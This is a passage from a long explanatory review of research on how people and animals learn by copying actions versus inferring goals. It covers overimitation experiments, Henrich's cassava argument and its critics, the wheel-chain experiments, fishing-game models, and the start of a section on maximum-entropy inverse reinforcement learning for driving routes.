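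Practiced and unpracticed dogs were both scored as copying on 38% of their opportunities, compared with 21% for dogs that saw no demonstration. But the unpracticed dogs mostly went to the box before getting the ball, while the practiced dogs tended to go afterward. Mackie and Huber conclude that the unpracticed dogs partly misunderstood the task, and that the practiced dogs copied for a social reason.

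That conclusion rests on a loose measure of copying, which counted a dog that only walked up to the box and looked at it. Dogs that had seen their owner step into the box did so themselves, with all four paws, on only 16 of 424 opportunities. Dogs that had not seen the demonstration did so not much less often, on 5 of 224. The practiced dogs had also been encouraged to step into the boxes beforehand, and that alone might have led them to return there once they had the ball.

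### Movements as goals

People sometimes move for the sake of the movement, as dancers do. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, propose that observers recognize this, and that this recognition may explain some overimitation. A child who watches an adult tap a box before opening it may conclude that the adult wanted both to tap the box and to open it.

They tested the first part of the proposal on adults, who watched an animated character called Tim jump and slide from side to side. One version also showed colored balls and boxes, so Tim appeared to be sorting the balls. All 26 people who saw this version named sorting, a goal outside the movements themselves. Another 102 people saw the same movements in an empty space, and 49% of them said Tim intended to make the movements. Most of this group also expected the pattern to continue, but people who guessed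 that an unseen object was involved did not consistently expect this.

People saw the movements themselves as Tim's goal only if the movements looked deliberate and were a poor way of getting anything else. When Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 people named the movements as his goal. When he moved directly towards a plausible goal, nobody thought he was moving for the sake of moving, but between 33% and 43% did when he also moved away again.

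Schachner and Carey explain the pattern with the Bayesian reasoning behind inverse planning. Some movement goal or other can account for any movement at all, so each particular one starts out very unlikely. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that Tim wants some outside result, and spreads the other 10% evenly over 1,000 movements he might want to make for their own sake. Each of those then has a probability of 0.0001. If there are balls to sort, an outside goal might produce the observed movements half the time, and the chance that Tim wanted the movements themselves is $0.0001/(0.0001+0.45)$, or about 0.02%. If the space is empty, an outside goal might produce them only once in 100,000 times. The chance then becomes $0.0001/(0.0001+0.000009)$, or about 92%. The observer settles on the movement as the goal only because every other goal explains it so badly. (The figures are again invented.)

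Experiments with younger learners fit this reasoning. Schachner and Carey cite one in which infants watched an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table. The infants copied the hopping more often when the mouse ended up at a bare spot than when it ended up in a toy house. Getting the mouse into the house was an obvious goal, but without the house, the only goal left to infer was the hopping itself.

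If this is right, overimitation can be a form of goal inference. The movement is part of the goal, as in the natural-pedagogy account of the forehead and the lamp, so a child trying to achieve the goal performs the same actions as a child who copies them. Researchers therefore can't tell which way a child learned just from whether the child performed the useless step.

Researchers can look at what the child changes. One object that Lyons and colleagues used had a wire basket, which the adult needlessly turned by an awkward handle on top. Of the children who copied the turn, 78% found an easier way to do it. They kept the useless turn but chose their own means, as an emulator would. This doesn't show why they wanted to turn the basket, because a child who thought the turn was necessary for getting the turtle would also look for the easiest way to do it.

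Schachner and Carey's account has difficulty explaining the result with the object in two halves. Acting on a separate half is an even worse way to get the turtle, so children should have been more likely to see the action as a goal in itself and copy it, but they copied it less. Perhaps the training had taught them to dismiss such actions, or they did not want to adopt the adult's odd goal when nobody was watching. Hoehl and colleagues note that in experiments where an adult stays in the room, children do copy actions that never touch the reward container, as they did with the wrist rotation that the bonobos ignored.

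People can also recognize a goal without adopting it. Someone who sees a stranger dancing doesn't usually join in. A child needs some further reason to share the adult's interest in tapping a box, which could be a rule or a wish to be like the adult. The social explanations and the movement explanation are therefore compatible, and both might apply to the same child.

### Beyond the box

Marin, Richert and Fong argue in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* (October 2026) that the details of these experiments may produce some of the results that researchers attribute to children's motives. Letting the child keep a sticker or having a friendly chat before the demonstration can encourage copying. Researchers rarely report these chats or how they answered children's questions. Such details matter most for choosing between explanations, because if the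 adult stays in the room in one experiment and leaves in another, the results may seem to support different theories when the children were only under different amounts of social pressure.

Most researchers also record only whether a child performed the useless step, so a child who taps the box once gets the same score as one who taps it five times. The order of the steps often doesn't count either. Marin and colleagues point out that many customs depend on these details. In Japan, the depth of a bow depends on the occasion and the person, and some prayers require a set number of repetitions in a fixed order. A child could get full marks for overimitation on a puzzle box without copying accurately enough to perform such a prayer correctly.

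Their critique, which contains no new experiment, limits what one can conclude about how often children copy useless steps in ordinary life, or whether they do it for the same reasons everywhere. It does not cast doubt on the basic finding, because too many experiments, with too many different objects, have found that children copy such steps.

Early comparisons between cultures found little difference in copying, but Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, note that all the non-Western groups in them had a long history of close contact with Western cultures. They gave a similar reward task to the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin, and to their farming neighbors, the Ngandu, and found variation. This result is also hard to interpret, because a group that copies less may have less interest in copying or may just find the task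 stranger.

Nearly all the tasks also end in something the child can see or hold. Marin and colleagues contrast them with preparing bread for the Day of the Dead, which Nahua children in Mexico help to make as an offering to their ancestors. A child can tell whether the bread has risen but can't see whether it has welcomed the ancestors, so the child can't use the outcome to find out which steps were useless.

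## The wheel and the cassava root: copying procedures nobody fully understands

A step that looks useless may also prevent harm that the person doing it cannot see. Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves, makes this argument about cassava, a starchy root also called manioc, in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. His argument is probably the strongest case for copying a procedure instead of working out what it is for. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of the relevant chapter.

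### Cassava and cyanide

Bitter varieties of cassava release cyanide when people eat them. A large dose soon causes vomiting and diarrhea. Smaller doses cause no obvious trouble at first but can lead to goiter, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs over the years. Boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate sickness, but leaves enough cyanide to cause slow poisoning.

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon process bitter cassava in several steps rather than just boiling it. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, the fiber and the starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fiber and starch to sit for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day. Henrich reports that societies in the Americas that have eaten bitter cassava for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning.

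He then imagines a Tukanoan mother who asks what all this work is for. She decides that the goal is to remove the bitterness, tries leaving out some steps, and finds that a much shorter procedure removes it. She has more time for her children, but they will develop the symptoms of cyanide poisoning years or decades later. They would have stayed healthy if she had copied every step without considering its purpose.

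The mother had a clue that she was wrong, because removing the bitterness explained only part of the procedure. She could have taken the unexplained steps as a sign that she had missed something, as infants may do when an adult uses her head to light a lamp even though her hands are free. The strength of that clue depends on how the steps became part of the procedure.

Henrich argues that people tend to learn from the healthier and more successful members of their community. Over generations, the cooking methods of healthy families spread, even if nobody knows which step kept those families healthy. A procedure with this history deserves more trust than a newly invented one. His argument also requires causal opacity, meaning that the cook can't tell what each step does, and a long delay before any harm appears.

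The delay matters because it rules out experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step takes the cook one unit of effort, and that leaving it out does harm equal to 50 units if the step prevents illness. Keeping the step is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that it does. If the illness came the next morning, the cook could skip the step once, see what happened and resume it if she fell ill. When the illness takes ten years to appear, she would suffer most of the harm before finding out, so she has to judge whether the chance is above 2% without testing it.

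Understanding a procedure could even make it work less well. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to decide where to look for caribou by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. Caribou can learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so Henrich suggests that the ritual helped by making the hunters' choice of location more or less random. A hunter who inferred that the goal was to find caribou, and went back to where he last saw some, might do worse. Henrich gives no hunting records to support this conjecture.

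### Whether the bread just tastes better

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin doubt that Tukanoan cooks need any faith in tradition. Anyone can notice that the laborious early steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Only the last step, letting the cassava sit, seems to have no purpose a cook could discover. Mercier and Morin therefore emailed Darna Dufour, the researcher whose measurements of cyanide at each stage Henrich relies on, to ask whether that step changes the taste.

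Dufour replied that the delay improves fermentation, which makes the bread taste more like sourdough and gives it a texture that Tukanoans prefer. People often commented on how good a woman's bread was. She also described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort". On this account, the imagined mother's mistake was to infer the wrong goal. A cook who thought the goal was good bread would let the cassava sit, which would protect her family from cyanide even if nobody knew the cyanide was there.

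*Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (Morin, 2016) gives a more general reason to doubt that traditions last because people copy them faithfully. Morin compares cultural transmission to a faulty photocopier that makes each copy darker than the page it was made from. After enough rounds the page is black, and from then on the machine makes perfect copies. Someone who saw only those later copies would think the photocopier worked. Similarly, a recipe may stay the same for centuries because it suits people's tastes, even though the same people would quickly change one that didn't.

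Mercier and Morin propose a test in which people from several cultures taste bread made from cassava that has sat for a few days and bread made from cassava that has not. If most of them preferred the first, taste alone could explain why cooks keep letting the cassava sit.

The opposite result would be harder to interpret. Tukanoans might prefer the sour bread because they grew up eating it, in which case their grandmothers could have kept the step out of conformity and passed on the taste too. Mercier and Morin admit this possibility. Henrich describes something similar in the Mexican highlands, where children gradually learn to enjoy the burn of chili peppers, which people naturally dislike. Henrich would have better evidence if cooks kept a step that removes cyanide and takes real effort but makes no difference to the taste.

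A reader's comment on Mercier and Morin's essay describes a real case of poisoning. The physician Hans Rosling traced a 1981 outbreak of paralysis to cassava that people had eaten straight from the fields. Everyone there knew that the roots needed three days of processing, but the harvest had failed, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, and farmers who had sold all of theirs came home too hungry to wait. Because they skipped the processing altogether, the outbreak can't show whether people would keep the one step whose benefit is hardest to notice. It does show that knowing a rule may not be enough to make people follow it when doing so becomes harder.

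### A wheel that got faster

Nobody watched the Tukanoan procedure develop, so it is hard to know how much its inventors understood. Maxime Derex and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 by having people in Lille improve a device over several artificial generations and testing what each person knew about it.

The device was a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track one meter long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives $12^4 = 20{,}736$ possible arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on its moment of inertia and its center of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up more easily. Moving the top weight and the downhill weight outward shifts the center of mass, which gives the wheel a better start but also raises the moment of inertia. The fastest wheels balance the two effects.

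The first 70 participants formed 14 chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster and saw its speed after every attempt. Everyone except the first person in a chain also saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Payment depended on both the participant's own wheels and the next person's, which gave participants a reason to pass on good arrangements.

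After the five attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. The two wheels differed in moment of inertia in five of the pairs and in center of mass in the other five.

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 meters per hour | 145.7 meters per hour |
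| Average test score out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel went about 154 meters per hour, so the chains closed nearly three-quarters of the gap to that speed, while the test scores stayed flat. Participants scored above the 3.3 or so expected from guessing, so Derex overstated the result a little when he told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that they "had no clue about why it works". Still, the fifth person had a much better wheel than the first without understanding it any better.

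The experiment shows that a chain of people can arrive at a design that none of them could explain, which supports the part of Henrich's argument about where good procedures come from. It doesn't test whether people should copy steps on trust, because the participants knew their goal and saw at once how well they had done, unlike a cook preparing cassava, whose mistakes take years to show.

### Passing on a theory

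Another 70 people did the same task, but each also wrote a short theory for the next person, beginning with the words "The wheel covers the distance faster when". Their wheels improved at about the same rate as the earlier ones, though they should have done better if understanding drives improvement. Test scores again barely changed, although the last people in the chains scored slightly higher than those who had inherited no theory.

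Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 about the center of mass, and only six about both. The other 18 received an irrelevant theory. People with an inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on test questions about inertia and worse on those about the center of mass. A theory about the center of mass had the reverse effect.

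This probably happened because the theories limited what people tried. Someone who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does. People in the first set of chains read no theory, but those who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge. The gap did no overall harm here because there were only two things to know, and learning more about one made up for learning less about the other. A bow or a recipe may depend on dozens of things, so a theory about one of those things could do more harm.

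In a later experiment, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) gave people theories that ranged from accurate to misleading. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* reports that an inherited theory narrowed the solutions people tried, whether or not it was accurate. A useless theory can therefore survive because people don't try the solutions that would refute it.

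Copying a finished design can lead people to try fewer alternatives than following a loose rule does. Perez and Derex (2026), in *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, asked 400 adults to assign eight guests to rooms without knowing who liked which room or neighbor. Some inherited a complete assignment from an earlier participant, some inherited only a rule that two particular guests should be neighbors, and some got no help. Over ten attempts, those with a complete assignment tried 7.8 different arrangements on average, compared with about 9.1 in each of the other groups. Both kinds of help raised total scores by more than 15%, with the complete assignment slightly ahead. The rules became more accurate over three generations when people passed on rules, but not when they passed on assignments.

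### How much understanding there was

Morin accepts that the participants in Lille understood the wheel poorly, but he told Scientific American that "learners do not tinker at random". They mostly avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in both respects, so some physical intuition guided their search. Derex and his colleagues agree that reasoning plays a part, but they disagree with Morin about how large that part is.

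Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that technology improves over generations mainly because humans are good at technical reasoning, meaning the ability to think about physical objects and apply what they learn in one situation to another. Osiurak, Claidière and Federico (2022), in *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning*, go further and argue that people need causal understanding even to reproduce someone else's use of a tool. If so, people may be unable to copy a technique without understanding some of it.

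Heyes says in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* that this challenge deserves an answer, because researchers who emphasize copying have deliberately said little about how the mind does it. But she points out that, although the evidence shows that people reason when they watch or use tools, they might be using the same general reasoning they apply to everything else. The evidence also comes from people in present-day Western societies, who may not be typical.

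The flat test scores are also open to doubt. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the task with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster, as before. Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants practiced building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

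That complaint is reasonable, but the written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding, because each participant had read the previous person's theory and could have repeated its good parts without understanding them.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*, avoid having to measure understanding by including a task in which it is impossible. They put 900 people into chains of five and gave them one of three tasks. Some adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four sliders that gave the same payoffs as the same settings on the wheel, but nobody mentioned a wheel to them. For the rest, the experimenters shuffled the payoffs at random among the settings, so there was no pattern to understand.

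Payoffs rose over the generations in all three groups. With shuffled payoffs, people could improve only by finding a good setting by chance and keeping it. They still gained about one penny per generation (the best setting paid 40 pence), so this kind of improvement does not require understanding.

Some understanding does help, though. In the first of two experiments by Saral and colleagues, people whose task had a pattern earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with shuffled payoffs. Much of that may have been luck, since people like to set all the sliders equally and equal settings happened to make good wheels. The second experiment removed this head start by making one weight heavier and rewarding slow wheels. The advantage fell to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. A rough idea of what works apparently helps people find approximately the right settings,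 but is less useful for fine adjustments.

People who could see the wheel did no better than those who saw only sliders. This counts against the idea that adjusting an existing design depends on a special talent for reasoning about physical objects, though inventing the wheel might.

### Hadza bows

Jacob Harris and Brian Wood studied people who, unlike the university students adjusting sliders, depend on a tool for food. They lived for several months with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), their questions included whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, and whether its speed would change if the gap between the string and the inside of the bow were larger.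 The researchers then compared the answers with engineering research.

The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom more than performance. Yet the bows work well enough to provide most of the meat in the Hadza diet, and boys as young as three start imitating how their elders make them.

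Partial knowledge today doesn't prove that the bow's inventors understood it only partially, because later generations could have lost some of what they knew. A man may also know how to make a good bow without being able to answer questions about one. Högberg and colleagues make this objection to the wheel test. Harris does not think the findings rule out a role for reasoning, since he and his colleagues also found parts of the technology that bow-makers seemed to understand.

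### When faithful copying loses

A procedure can stop being useful when circumstances change. People usually just boil the varieties of cassava that contain little cyanide. A cook who moved to a place where only those varieties grew, and who copied her mother's method exactly, would still spend a quarter of her day removing a poison that was hardly there. Dufour's measurements make the procedure much easier to understand, and a cook who knew about them could shorten it without risking her family's health.

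Some inherited steps were never useful. Derex and colleagues give the example of early jet engines, whose engineers arbitrarily chose to attach the turbine blades near the inner end of the airfoil. Heat passed from the blades into the disc that held them, so they had to make the disc from a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel. Nobody noticed the flaw for many years, even though the engineers understood their machine far better than the students in Lille understood the wheel.

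Selection also removes only practices that make people less likely to survive or to be copied. According to the University of Notre Dame essay, traditions that help a community survive needn't be efficient or pleasant. A custom of grating cassava for an hour could last for centuries even if the grating were pointless, as long as the families who did it were otherwise healthy and admired.

*Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* describes theoretical models in which people copy more when they can't easily predict what an alternative would bring. They then try fewer alternatives, so a poor tradition can survive longer. With cassava, the delay before harm appears makes it dangerous to drop a necessary step from the recipe, and it also makes it hard to discover that another step does nothing.

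## The fishing game: when inferring a goal earns more than copying

How well copying works depends partly on how often circumstances change. Researchers can vary this in a computer game, though not for a cassava recipe, and can count what each way of learning earns. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025) did this with a fishing game in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*. They also tested whether people put more effort into inferring a goal when more money depends on it.

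The game has three boats and three kinds of fish, and only one kind is worth points at any time. Each boat mostly catches one kind and occasionally another. Players know which boat catches what, but they don't know which fish is valuable, and the valuable fish changes every six or seven days. On about two-thirds of the days they watch a computer-controlled mentor, who knows the valuable fish and always takes the best boat available. On the other days they choose a boat themselves, and they find out what they earned only at the end of a 17-day block.

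Only two of the three boats are available on any day. If all three were available every day, the mentor would always take the best boat for the valuable fish, and copying the mentor would lead a player to the same choices as inferring the goal.

### Three days with the mentor

At the start of each block, the player watches for three days and then chooses for one. The days are arranged so that copying and inferring the goal lead to different boats. The names in this example are invented, but the percentages follow the game.

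| | Trout | Perch | Carp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red boat | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Blue boat | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Green boat | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Suppose trout are valuable. On the first day only the blue and green boats are available, and the mentor takes green, because a 20% chance of trout is better than none. On the second day the choice is between red and blue, and the mentor takes red. The third day is like the first, so the mentor takes green again. On the fourth day the player must choose between red and green.

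Levy and colleagues modeled two kinds of copying. One-step copying repeats whatever the mentor did last, so it takes the green boat. Reinforcement-style copying keeps a running value $Q$ for each boat. When the mentor takes a boat, its value moves towards 1, and the value of the boat the mentor passed over moves towards −1:

$$Q_{\text{taken}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{taken}} + \alpha\,(1 - Q_{\text{taken}}), \qquad Q_{\text{passed over}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{passed over}} + \alpha\,(-1 - Q_{\text{passed over}})$$

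The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the values start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then after the third day the red boat has a value of 0.5 and the green boat, which the mentor took twice, has a value of 0.75. This model also takes the green boat, as it would with any learning rate between 0 and 1.

The goal-inferring model uses a simple form of Bayesian inverse planning to infer which fish would explain the mentor's choices. Taking green over blue on the first day rules out perch, since blue is the better boat for perch. Taking red over blue on the second day rules out carp, since blue catches some carp and red catches none. That leaves trout. The third day's choice fits trout, but it would also fit carp if the valuable fish had changed overnight.

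Suppose the model assigns an 80% chance to the valuable fish staying the same from one day to the next, and a 10% chance to a switch to each of the others. After the third day, the probability of trout is $0.8/(0.8+0.1)$, or about 89%, and the probability of carp is 11%. Ignoring the chance of another change before the fourth day, the red boat has a $0.89 \times 0.8$, or 71%, chance of catching the valuable fish. The green boat has a $0.89 \times 0.2 + 0.11 \times 0.8$, or 27%, chance, so the model chooses the red boat.

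The copying models go wrong because they don't account for the fact that the mentor took the green boat only when the red one was missing. Behavioral cloning could account for which boats were available, but it would still have to guess between red and green, because the mentor never chose between them.

### How often the valuable fish changes

Levy and colleagues then simulated whole games of 150 days, varying how often the valuable fish changed and how predictable each boat's catch was. They ran 250 games for each combination of settings. Goal inference clearly outperformed reinforcement-style copying only when the chance of a change was between about 0.1 and 0.2 per day, or about once every five to ten days. When changes were much rarer or much more frequent, the two strategies earned similar amounts.

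When the valuable fish hardly ever changes, reinforcement-style copying has time to learn the right order of boats. If trout stay valuable, the mentor takes the red boat whenever it is available, green only when red is missing, and never blue. The copier therefore correctly gives red the highest value and blue the lowest, without using any information about trout. When the valuable fish changes almost daily, yesterday's choice reveals little about today's best boat, even to a player who infers the goal. When the fish changes at an intermediate rate, goal inference can adjust within a day or two, while the copier's values still reflect the previous fish.

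However, goal inference's advantage over one-step copying was greatest when the valuable fish rarely changed, and it shrank steadily as changes became more frequent. A copier that remembers only the last choice gains nothing from a long stable period. Stability therefore makes copying a good substitute for goal inference only if the copier learns from many demonstrations.

Goal inference also had a larger advantage over both kinds of copying when catches were more predictable. If every boat caught all three fish about equally often, knowing which fish was valuable would hardly help a player choose a boat.

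### Ten times the reward

Inferring a goal often takes more work than copying, so it may not be worth the effort when little is at stake. This cost-benefit account of how people choose between the two comes from research on people learning alone, who can either repeat actions that were rewarded before or learn how the task works and plan ahead. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes the first method as fast but inflexible and the second as slow and deliberate. Later work by Kool and colleagues found that people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning earned more.

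Levy and colleagues recruited 300 people online to test whether this also applies to learning from others. They analyzed data from 226, excluding those who seemed to choose at random or repeatedly failed a comprehension check. Half of the eight blocks were "festival days", when a valuable fish earned ten times as much. The fish changed at the rate that gave goal inference its greatest advantage in the simulations.

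On the diagnostic fourth day, an average of 62% of players' choices matched the prediction of goal inference. The researchers also fitted their models to all the choices. In the table, a lower score means a better fit after a penalty for extra parameters.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Goal emulation | 15,102 |
| Reinforcement-style copying | 15,961 |
| One-step copying | 16,671 |
| Goal emulation with reinforcement-style copying | 15,106 |
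| Goal emulation with one-step copying | 14,670 |
| Goal emulation with one-step copying, mixture varies with stakes | 14,795 |

The best model gave most of the weight to goal emulation and the rest to one-step copying. Players may have inferred the goal most of the time, but repeated the mentor's last choice when their attention lapsed or they couldn't make sense of that choice.

Raising the stakes tenfold made no detectable difference. When the model let the weight on goal emulation vary with the stakes, the weight was 0.64 at low stakes and 0.63 at high stakes. On the diagnostic days, the odds of a goal-based choice were also almost identical, though the margin of error includes odds about a quarter higher at high stakes. The total bonus was at most $3.50, so even a festival catch was worth only cents.

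Levy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the game made goal inference too easy. Players already knew what each boat caught and had only three possible goals to consider. People may make such simple inferences without much effort, in which case they would have no reason to reserve them for festival days. A game with more possible goals, or with boats whose catches players had to work out, would be a fairer test of the cost-benefit account.

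### Which method seems reliable

The fishing game is adapted from a slot-machine game by Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*. They proposed that people rely on goal inference when it gives a clear answer and otherwise copy. Two groups of 30 people played the slot-machine game while a scanner recorded their brain activity. It used colored tokens instead of fish, and another person's recorded choices instead of a mentor's.

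Charpentier and colleagues changed the valuable color either once or five times in a block of 30 trials. They also varied how often a machine gave its most common color, which was 75% of the time in predictable blocks and 50% in the others. Using their model, they estimated a 60% chance that a player relied on goal inference when the machines were predictable and the valuable color changed five times, and a 47% chance when the machines were less predictable and the color changed once. In the second group, the estimates were 55% and 43%.

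These percentages come from a model that assumes people shift between methods, so they are weak evidence that people do. A better test is to fit a pure copying model and a pure goal-inference model separately in each condition. Goal inference fitted better whenever the machines were predictable, and copying fitted better when they were unpredictable and the valuable color was stable. When the machines were unpredictable and the color changed often, neither model fitted better. The second group showed the same pattern.

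Activity in two brain regions tracked the model's estimate of how reliable goal inference was. One was the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to switching between learning strategies when people learn on their own. The other was the left temporoparietal junction, which is active when people think about other people's minds. Both results replicated in the second group, but the first group's signals for reinforcement-style copying did not. The researchers then tried one-step copying instead, which fitted people's choices better in both groups. A region involved in preparing movements responded when the other player switched machines.

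Charpentier and colleagues chose one-step copying after seeing the data, so it needed an independent test, which the fishing game provided. In *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, Gonzalez and Chang worry more broadly that models developed on one tightly controlled game may not describe how people learn from each other elsewhere. The fishing game doesn't settle that, since it is almost the same as the original game.

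Reliability and effort are hard to separate in the slot-machine game, because unpredictable machines make the goal both less certain and harder to work out. Raising the stakes separates them, because it makes a correct inference more valuable but no easier. Raising the stakes had no effect in the fishing game, which fits the idea that people go by reliability alone. It would also fit the cost-benefit account if inferring the goal took almost no effort.

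Levy and colleagues also cite *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (Charpentier, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on whether people learn from their own rewards or from watching someone else. People relied more on their own experience after a large reward, but how much the rewards varied made no difference. Levy and colleagues say that the size of the rewards made no difference, which is not quite right. The effect of a large reward is not a clean test of stakes, though, because a large reward on the last turn also suggests that the last choice was a good one.

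### Choosing whether to watch at all

People do weigh benefits against drawbacks when the drawbacks are easy to see. In a game from *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), players had to reach a treasure chest behind a colored barrier. They needed an amulet to pass the barrier, and only one of several identical-looking wizards had it. At each step they could move or stand still and watch another character, who usually knew which wizard to visit but might want a different chest.

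The best model of the players' choices compared the expected cost of searching right away with that of watching first. To estimate what watching would reveal, it inferred the other character's goal and simulated where that character would go next. Its predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their actual watching times at 0.90 to 0.95. A version that inferred goals but ignored the cost of watching predicted too much watching. When the wizards were close by, people hardly watched.

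This is compatible with the festival-day result. Ying and colleagues' players were saving steps in a game and deciding whether to watch someone, while the fishing players were deciding how to interpret a choice they had already seen. People might be good at deciding whether to watch someone without adjusting how hard they think about a choice they have seen.

### Advice for the next generation

A group can also come to favor goals over procedures, or the reverse, without anyone comparing the two. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, had 1,093 people play another fishing game in 12 chains of six generations. Each player chose between baits, then left written advice. The researchers passed on successful players' advice more often, without telling anyone.

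In half of the chains, each bait kept catching the same fish. By the last generation, 96% of the messages in these chains mentioned a bait and only 24% mentioned a fish. In the other chains, the baits swapped fish between generations, and 79% of the final messages mentioned a fish. Most messages in these chains still mentioned baits, often to explain which bait caught which fish, though this was out of date by the time anyone read it. This may be why only the stable chains improved over the generations.

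In this experiment, the same fish stayed valuable while the way to catch it changed. Levy and colleagues' game instead changed which fish was valuable and kept the boats the same. Goal inference helped there because players could keep watching a mentor who knew the new goal. Advice about a goal that is written down only once is useful only until the goal changes.

### Learning to value what others choose

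Value shaping is a middle way between copying an action and inferring a goal. The learner treats someone else's choice as if it had brought the learner a reward. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*. People repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won more often. Between their own turns, they saw which symbol another player chose but not whether that player won.

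When the other player was skilled, value shaping described people's choices better than two alternatives. The first was that a demonstration affected only the learner's next choice, but its influence lasted longer. The second was that learners inferred how much the demonstrator valued each symbol and used this to guide their own choices. When the other player was unskilled, people mostly ignored the demonstrations. Two experiments with 24 and 44 people produced these findings, and a third with 302 gave the same result.

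The two symbols always appeared together, so inferring the demonstrator's preferences had little advantage over copying. Value shaping would probably do badly in the fishing game. It updates $Q$ for the chosen action by the same rule as reinforcement-style copying, $Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(1-Q)$. In value shaping, the learner's own rewards also change $Q$ and can correct a misleading demonstration, but players in the fishing game don't see their rewards while they play.

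In a maze, where learners do find rewards for themselves, value shaping can work well without goal inference. Besides the simulated learners described earlier, which followed an expert, Keßler and colleagues tested some that added a bonus to the value of each move they saw the expert make. These learners soon did as well as the expert, even without a map, and continued to do so after the expert left. A high value for one move also raises the values of moves that lead to it, so the benefit can spread beyond the expert's path.

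Swapping two rewards hurt these learners at first, because some bonuses now pointed to the wrong place, but those with a map recovered. New starting positions caused only a brief dip. In the unchanged maze, however, the followers with a map eventually overtook these learners. Keßler and colleagues didn't include a learner that inferred the expert's goal, so it is unclear how much goal inference would have added. The expert also sought the same rewards as the learners. If it had wanted something else, the bonuses would have misled them until their own rewards corrected the error.

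## Driving routes in Google Maps: learning what drivers want at large scale

Players in the fishing game had only three possible goals to consider. A driver weighs time against tolls, rough surfaces and awkward turns. A recorded trip shows the destination, but a program that infers what drivers want has to estimate how much each of these factors matters. Speed alone often doesn't explain the choice of route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 trips followed the route that a commercial planning program considered fastest.

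### Better routes are exponentially more likely

The standard way to estimate these preferences is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed using the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as its miles of interstate and its number of hard left turns. Each feature has a weight, and the cost of a route is the weighted sum of its features. (A cost is a negative reward.) The probability that a driver takes a route is then

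$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{-\text{cost}(\text{route})}}{\sum_{\text{all routes}} e^{-\text{cost}}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole routes. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each one-unit drop in reward divides a route's probability by about 2.7.

Training adjusts the weights until the predicted features match the observed ones. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model's predicted routes for those trips should have the same totals on average. If the model predicts too many bridges, training increases the penalty for crossing one.

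Matching the totals isn't enough, though, because a model could do that by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles on that trip. The principle of maximum entropy, which rules this out, is to use the probability distribution that spreads probability most evenly while still matching the totals. The exponential formula follows from that choice.

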